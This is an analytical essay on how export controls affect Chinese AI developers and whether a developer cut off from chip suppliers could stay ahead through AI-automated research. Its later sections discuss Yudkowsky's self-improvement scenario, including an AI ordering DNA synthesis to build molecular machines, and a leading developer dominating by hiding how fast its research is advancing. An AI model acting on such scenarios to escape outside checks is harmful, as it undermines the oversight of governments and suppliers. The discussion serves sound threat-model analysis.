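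A developer that relies on distillation will also always be behind, because it can't copy a model it has no access to. But it doesn't depend on any single American developer. After OpenAI and Anthropic blocked Moonshot, it turned to models from Google and Meta, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. To cut Moonshot off, all the leading American developers would have to block it at once, and Meta and others have published some models that anyone can download.

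### How far behind are they?

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The estimate compares released models' combined scores on many benchmarks. The leading American companies have stronger models they haven't released, so the real gap is probably somewhat larger. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected China to match American models during 2025. That didn't happen, but the gap didn't grow very large.

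The gap in computing power is much wider. About 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has the equivalent of 2.8 million H100 chips, including rented machines, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

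It is possible to convert this difference into time. If the computing power behind leading models grows fourfold a year, a developer with 1/r as much as its rival is behind by

lag in months = 12 × ln r ÷ ln 4

A sevenfold disadvantage in computing power implies a lag of about 17 months. This estimate is crude, because it treats a whole country as one developer and most of its machines don't train frontier models. Still, the measured gap is less than half as long. Chinese developers must have made up the difference through other means, such as efficient designs, published research, distillation and concentrating their machines on fewer projects. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at Finland's central bank, notes that they also relax some accuracy requirements to save money and time.

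The developers mostly blame a shortage of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the chip embargo was the company's problem and that money never had been. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the November rule, "It sets everyone back in China." These remarks could be lobbying. In its December 2025 technical paper on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributes the model's weaker general knowledge to having used less computing power in training. This admission is more convincing because a company has little to gain from pointing out a flaw in its own product.

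### Have the controls worked?

Export controls hold China back only if computing power matters, Chinese developers would buy more of it if they could, and their substitutes fall short. DeepSeek's paper and Moonshot's warning support the claim that computing power matters.

It is less obvious whether Chinese developers would buy more chips if they could, because they have much less money than American developers. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI. But Tencent has more money for chips than it can spend. It had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (more than $4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that Tencent may now move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers and expects to spend less overall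 than in 2026.

The same report shows that the substitutes don't meet the need. Chinese chip production can't keep up with demand, and TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers, offering them 28nm and 40nm processes instead. But American rules explain only part of the shortage in 2026, because Beijing refused most of the H200s it could have had.

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that the controls would hand the Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are indeed shifting money to suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon or to their own chip designs. But the extra orders will speed up self-supply only if they lead to more chips being made. Huawei already has more demand than it can meet, and it is short of memory and foundry capacity. Both depend on restricted equipment, and more money expands them only slowly.

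Huang also assumes that China would have kept buying from Nvidia if Washington had allowed it. Beijing set up its main semiconductor investment fund in 2014, eight years before the chip controls, and its treatment of the H20 and H200 suggests that it would have pushed companies towards domestic chips anyway. The controls probably made that policy more urgent and gave Chinese companies less reason to resist it. The controls might still prove self-defeating in the 2030s if the EUV project succeeds, but there is little sign of that in output so far.

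A complete cut-off would probably have set Chinese developers back much more than the seven-month gap suggests, because the controls leaked. DeepSeek's V3 ran on chips that were legal when Nvidia sold them, smugglers may have supplied a third of the computing power inside China, and Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Nvidia chips. The gap is still useful evidence, despite the more sceptical view that the controls leaked too much for anyone to judge them. Smuggled chips cost more and come without normal support, and even with the leaks China ended up with about a tenth of the world's AI computing power.

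The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers less than the controls' supporters hoped, and the leaks are a large part of the reason. The February deadline should give a better test, because some Chinese developers rely on rented machines more than others. Moonshot used many Nvidia chips abroad, while DeepSeek trains inside China. If Moonshot's releases slow down in 2027 and DeepSeek's don't, the likely cause is the loss of rented capacity. If both slow down, the cause could be something that affects both companies, such as losing access to American models for distillation.

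Researchers would have to count working chips to find out whether the controls speed up China's production of its own chips, since Huawei's revenue can rise through higher prices alone. They could also take new accelerators apart to see who made the processor and the memory. Huang's argument would look much stronger if Huawei were producing far more chips than Epoch AI forecasts for 2028, with memory made entirely in China.

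### Foreign machines in a national programme

China has advantages that few other buyers could match. The third phase of its semiconductor fund, set up in 2024, has about $47 billion, and the government can press companies to buy domestic chips that are worse than imported ones. Yet SMIC still prints its best chips on ASML's older machines, and Chinese customers accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. Even the Shenzhen prototype uses parts from old ASML machines, according to Reuters. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States.

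A single company would find it harder to replace its suppliers. Anthropic's public share sale brought in nearly twice as much as that Chinese fund holds, but Anthropic can't order other companies to buy its early, unreliable chips so that a factory gains experience. Chinese developers also have a home market where OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models. If an American developer gave up Nvidia and TSMC for its own inferior chips, its customers could switch to a competitor the same day.

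## Could a developer cut off from its suppliers stay at the frontier?

Chinese developers lost access to some suppliers, but they could still smuggle or rent foreign chips and learn from stronger American models. A leading developer that lost every supplier would be worse off, because it would have nobody ahead of it to copy. Suppose such a developer can buy nothing more from tomorrow, not even spare parts. It keeps its accelerators, staff, data and electricity supply, along with any machines it rents under existing contracts, while its rivals go on buying as before.

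### How quickly the machines would fail

Something would break on the first day. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, as Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recounts. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these stops and faulty memory another 72. Tom's Hardware extrapolated from those 220 stops to a failure rate of about 9 per cent a year:

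220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.09

Many of those GPUs probably weren't permanently broken, because a GPU that stops a job often works again after a restart. Lablup, a South Korean company that makes software for running clusters, recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's B200s, a rate of 22 a year for every 100 GPUs. Ten of the failures produced an error code, and for all ten Nvidia recommends resetting the GPU, rebooting the server or restarting the program. Faults were also concentrated in a few servers, with three of the 63 accounting for more than half of the occasions when operators left a server out of a job. A developer without spare parts could take such servers out of use and use their parts to repair others.

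In a well-run data centre today, probably fewer than 30 per cent of GPUs fail permanently each year. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes a 30 per cent failure rate for computing hardware, based on the Titan supercomputer in Tennessee, which ran 18,688 GPUs between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, about a third would be left after three years (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). But Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, points out that over 95 per cent of the GPUs in the best-cooled part of Titan's cabinets survived that long. *GATE*'s average also includes GPUs with worse cooling and some that failed unusually early.

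Companies often replace working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity, but a developer that couldn't buy new chips would keep the old ones. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gives its chips and servers a useful life of five to six years, according to Fortune (2026). Goedecke traces the popular claim that data-centre GPUs last three years at most to one remark by an unnamed Google architect, probably in a paid interview. Newer GPUs may be less reliable, however. H100s have memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

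The network should last well. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* also cites Alibaba's finding that 0.057 per cent of the links between servers and their switches fail each month, or about 0.7 per cent a year. The developer would still need spare machines to take over when others failed. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, projected that large clusters need 5 to 20 per cent extra capacity. Without this reserve, the developer would have to set aside machines it was already using. A failed electrical transformer could do more damage than thousands of failed GPUs, since a replacement takes more than two years even for a customer who can order one.

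If 9 per cent of the accelerators failed each year, which is probably pessimistic, the developer would still have 83 per cent of them after two years. Its data would remain usable but become increasingly out of date on current events. The developer might lose its staff first, if they came to believe they could do better work elsewhere.

### Falling behind with working machines

The developer would fall behind much faster than its machines failed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, so suppose the cut-off developer starts with 10 per cent. The AI chips sold each quarter have 2.5 times as much computing power as those sold a year earlier, according to Epoch AI. If sales keep growing at that rate, the world's installed stock will grow at about the same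 rate, because most of it will always be recent. After t years,

share = 10% ÷ 2.5ᵗ

To make up for having fewer chips, the developer would need better software efficiency, meaning it gets more from the same amount of computing. The table, which doesn't account for failed machines, shows how much more the developer's efficiency would have to improve than a rival's.

| Time since cut-off | Share of world computing power | Share if 9% of chips fail each year | Extra efficiency to match a rival growing 2.5-fold a year | Extra efficiency to match a rival growing fourfold a year |
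|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4% | 3.6% | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| 2 years | 1.6% | 1.3% | 6.25 times | 16 times |
| 3 years | 0.6% | 0.5% | 16 times | 64 times |

The last column is more realistic for a developer competing with the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025.

These gains would have to come on top of the progress every developer makes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that algorithms normally become three to ten times as efficient each year. If a rival's software improved threefold and its hardware grew 2.5-fold, the cut-off developer would have to improve its software 7.5-fold to keep up.

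The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, gives an idea of how soon users would notice. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, according to Epoch AI. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold (by a factor of e). A 2.5-fold disadvantage therefore costs

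6.5 × ln 2.5 ≈ 6 points

If that disadvantage built up steadily over a year, a developer with a two-point lead would lose it in about four months.

The developer would fall behind even faster at running AI agents, which do long tasks by themselves. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips account for much of the difference, and the cut-off developer wouldn't have them.

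A developer cut off from its suppliers could gain some time by no longer serving users. OpenAI used about half its computing power to serve users in 2025, so a developer like it could double the amount available for research. If its rivals' computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, they would cancel out that advantage in nine months.

A rich developer could survive without customers for a while. Anthropic's operating costs were about $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its reserves, credit and November fundraising came to about $264 billion, enough to cover costs at that rate for nearly four years without any revenue, unless lenders withdrew the credit. But money would be of limited use to a developer if nobody would sell it chips. The greater harm from losing customers would be that rivals would earn the revenue and use it to buy more chips.

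### Yudkowsky and Hanson

The argument that a developer could improve its software 2.5 times as fast as every rival relies on AI taking over the research, because that pace seems impossible for a team of ordinary researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made an early version of the argument in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. Both thought AI could make growth far faster than ever before, but they disagreed about whether that growth would happen inside one project or across the whole economy.

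Yudkowsky argued that human inventors have improved their tools for centuries without changing their brains. An AI that improved its own design would also become a better designer, so each improvement would help it find the next. He compared this process, called recursive self-improvement, to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average but grows by itself once the average is even slightly above one. He thought a single project could pass that point and leave the rest of the world behind in weeks or even hours.

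This could keep a developer without suppliers at the frontier only if AI can do the research and the research can advance without a growing supply of chips. The gains would also have to compound, and the developer would eventually have to turn its lead in software into new hardware.

Hanson objected that progress usually comes from many small improvements in different places. Companies and cities get richer by trading with others that know how to do things they can't, and a project that tried to make everything itself would give up most of the world's progress. Farming and industry each made growth much faster, and the gains spread well beyond the first place to adopt them. He expected the same of AI, with many developers improving different parts and selling or copying them.

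Events since then have mostly supported Hanson on this point. Frontier AI depends on thousands of companies, several developers have stayed close together, and Chinese developers have remained within about seven months of American ones despite having far fewer chips. Yudkowsky's picture of a small team with a brilliant idea and modest hardware looks especially wrong. But Hanson also expected AI to need a large stock of specialised knowledge built up piece by piece, and most of the progress came instead from a few general methods applied on a huge scale. That makes it easier to imagine one developer improving the whole system.

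Hanson's objection also applies less to ideas than to goods, because a developer that couldn't buy chips could still read its rivals' papers and download their open models.

### Research without more chips

The part of the argument best supported by evidence from 2026 is that AI can do research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research and development in August, and Claude has beaten human experts at choosing experiments. But the tasks that still need people can slow down the rest, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this dependence. In the model, better AI does more research with the same chips and also takes over tasks that only people could do before.

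That paper leaves out the possibility that a shortage of chips for experiments slows research. This is the main worry for the cut-off developer, because AI could do the work of many more researchers without providing any more machines to test their ideas on. How much the developer would gain from this extra labour depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the price of computing falls by 1 per cent relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ per cent more computing per researcher. Inputs are called substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

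Economists often write this relationship as

research = (½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is computing power for experiments and L is research labour, here with equal weights. Suppose K and L both start at 1, and AI then multiplies L by 100 while K stays the same.

| σ | Research output |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much |
| 0.5 | just under twice as much |
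| 0 | no increase |

(At σ = 1 and σ = 0, the formula has to be evaluated as a limit.) If σ is below 1, research output has a ceiling, no matter how clever or numerous the AI researchers are.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power per employee rose a lot as chips became cheaper relative to staff, which gives an estimate of 2.58. A value that high would greatly help a developer with plenty of AI researchers and a fixed number of chips, because the researchers could substitute for additional chips.

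They then measured the second input in experiments close to the size of a frontier model, rather than in raw computing power, because results from a small model may not carry over to a much larger one. Frontier models have grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing itself got cheaper. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10. In their model σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

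The second version seems closer to the cut-off developer's problem, since the developer has to match rivals whose models keep growing. But the data behind this version are worse. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research used a third as much computing power as its training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs 10 per cent. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't matter much, but Whitfill and Wu warn that their second result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

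In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Eth and Davidson answer the objection about chips by noting that better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need, so a developer with a fixed number of chips could run more and more of them. This works if the experiments stay the same size, but Whitfill and Wu point out that the same algorithms also make the frontier model more powerful. If a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the frontier model's size, the number of useful experiments doesn't rise.

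AI systems doing research could get round a shortage of computing power by learning more from small tests. A developer that could reliably predict a large model's behaviour from experiments a thousandth of its size could run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-size test needs. Human researchers already do this to some extent, so AI would need to do it much better to make a large difference. Claude's more efficient choice of experiments suggests some improvement, but a 2.3-fold saving would make up for less than a year of growth in the world's chip supply.

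Running the AI researchers would also take chips away from their experiments. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling about every month. If agents started with 1 per cent of a fixed stock of chips and their use of computing power kept doubling monthly, they would need the whole stock in under seven months.

Some better algorithms may not work without more computing power for training. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a finding by Gundlach and others that recent algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. They illustrate an extreme case with

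capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. A developer with fixed T could gain by improving A until the two were equal, and after that it would gain nothing. The researchers also suggest a more hopeful reading. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips each year, so a developer that knew it would get no more might look for different ones.

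The leading developers' behaviour suggests they don't expect research by AI to replace computing power soon. Anthropic has some of the best AI researchers available, but it still paid high prices for short-term computing power in 2026. This is only moderate evidence that research by AI and computing power are complements, because Anthropic needed much of that capacity to serve customers.

### Whether the gains would compound

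Even if AI can do the research with the chips available, progress may slow as the easy improvements run out. Eth and Davidson argue that feedback could overcome these diminishing returns and produce what they call a software intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues work out the condition for a more modest outcome, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as chips and staff. A cut-off developer would face almost exactly this lack of growth.

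In their model, better algorithms produce a more capable AI, which then helps to find better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1, as in Yudkowsky's reactor. The return to research has been about 1 in past data, since research effort and algorithmic efficiency both roughly tripled each year. The last number is 6.5, based on the relationship between computing power and the Epoch index. The middle number therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

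Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. By spring 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That implies

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. Research as a whole also improves less than the work of individual engineers, because it needs chips as well as labour.

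The 9 per cent is an average, though, and recent models have probably helped more than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each point would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. If the real gain was only twofold, each of those points would have added 9 per cent. So the evidence suggests compounding was too weak over this period as a whole, but it doesn't rule out that the leaders were approaching the threshold by late 2026.

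Forecasters have disagreed about how soon faster growth might arrive. In August 2025 the median expert estimate was a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, put the chance at 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Even if Clark is right, the gains might not compound, because each successor might be harder to improve than the last.

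A spurt could also end quickly. AI is especially good at improving things that a program can measure, such as how fast code runs on a chip. If that code already uses half of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. A developer might have an extraordinary year of such gains and then find that AI helps much less with the remaining problems.

Crossing the threshold also wouldn't be enough if rivals crossed it at about the same time. They would have the same loop inside their companies and a second one through the economy, in which better models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips for still better models. A developer cut off from its suppliers would have only the first loop, so to win it would have to start accelerating well before its rivals and keep them from learning how.

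### From better software to a chip factory

The developer would eventually need new machines. Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that a very advanced AI could do without ordinary factories. It might design proteins, email their DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, and have someone mix the results to produce the first parts of a molecular machine. This plan would still need a laboratory to accept the order, and nobody has built such a machine.

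A conventional factory takes years. TSMC's first Arizona plant took about four and a half years, and even Terafab's much faster schedule relies on outside suppliers. A developer that was cut off for four and a half years would have to make up for a difference in computing power of

2.5^4.5 ≈ 62 times

On the Epoch index that is about 27 points, far more than the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

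AI could shorten the work, since it might be much faster than today's engineers at planning the factory, designing its machines and finding out why the first wafers failed. But the developer would have to make lithography machines, pure silicon and gas-handling equipment without buying the tools for making them. It would also need a site and permission to build on it, in a country where local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, by a count that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

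Events in 2026 support this part of the argument least. AI made remarkable progress in mathematics and software that year, while chips, memory and grid connections stayed scarce. A proof or a program can be finished and tested on a computer, but a new lithography machine has to be built before anyone can find out what is wrong with it.

### A leader that keeps buying

Defenders of the argument can reply that a leader doesn't need to be self-sufficient if it can keep its suppliers for long enough. No supplier has to cut off a customer that pays well, and a developer with the best model can probably pay more than anyone else. It could keep buying chips, use its strongest models for its own research, and become hard to catch before any supplier wanted to stop it.

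Trade can increase a leader's share of the world's chips. In an example from Epoch AI, the two largest developers start with 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Their share reaches about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent within five. If suppliers stopped selling to a developer with 40 per cent, its share would fall to 10 per cent in about a year and a half, assuming the world total grew 2.5-fold a year. A lead in software could keep the developer at the frontier for longer.

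In this version, developers get ahead by trading, as Hanson argues, but trade doesn't spread the gains widely enough to stop one of them from dominating. This is much more plausible than a developer outrunning the world in isolation. It also fits what happened in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic probably increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole.

The leading developer's trading partners can respond to its lead. To pay for more chips, the developer has to sell access to its models, which gives rivals a chance to learn from the models' answers. If it keeps its best model to itself, it gives up some of that revenue. Some suppliers are also competitors. If Anthropic were overtaking Google, it would be doing so with machines rented from Google, and SpaceX will soon be able to end its agreements with Anthropic at 90 days' notice. A government that feared one company's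 growing power could also restrict that company's supplies, as the American government has done to Chinese developers.

A leading developer might still pull ahead before any supplier acted, especially if it could hide how much faster its research had become. But its chip orders could make a supplier suspicious, even if the supplier didn't understand the research.
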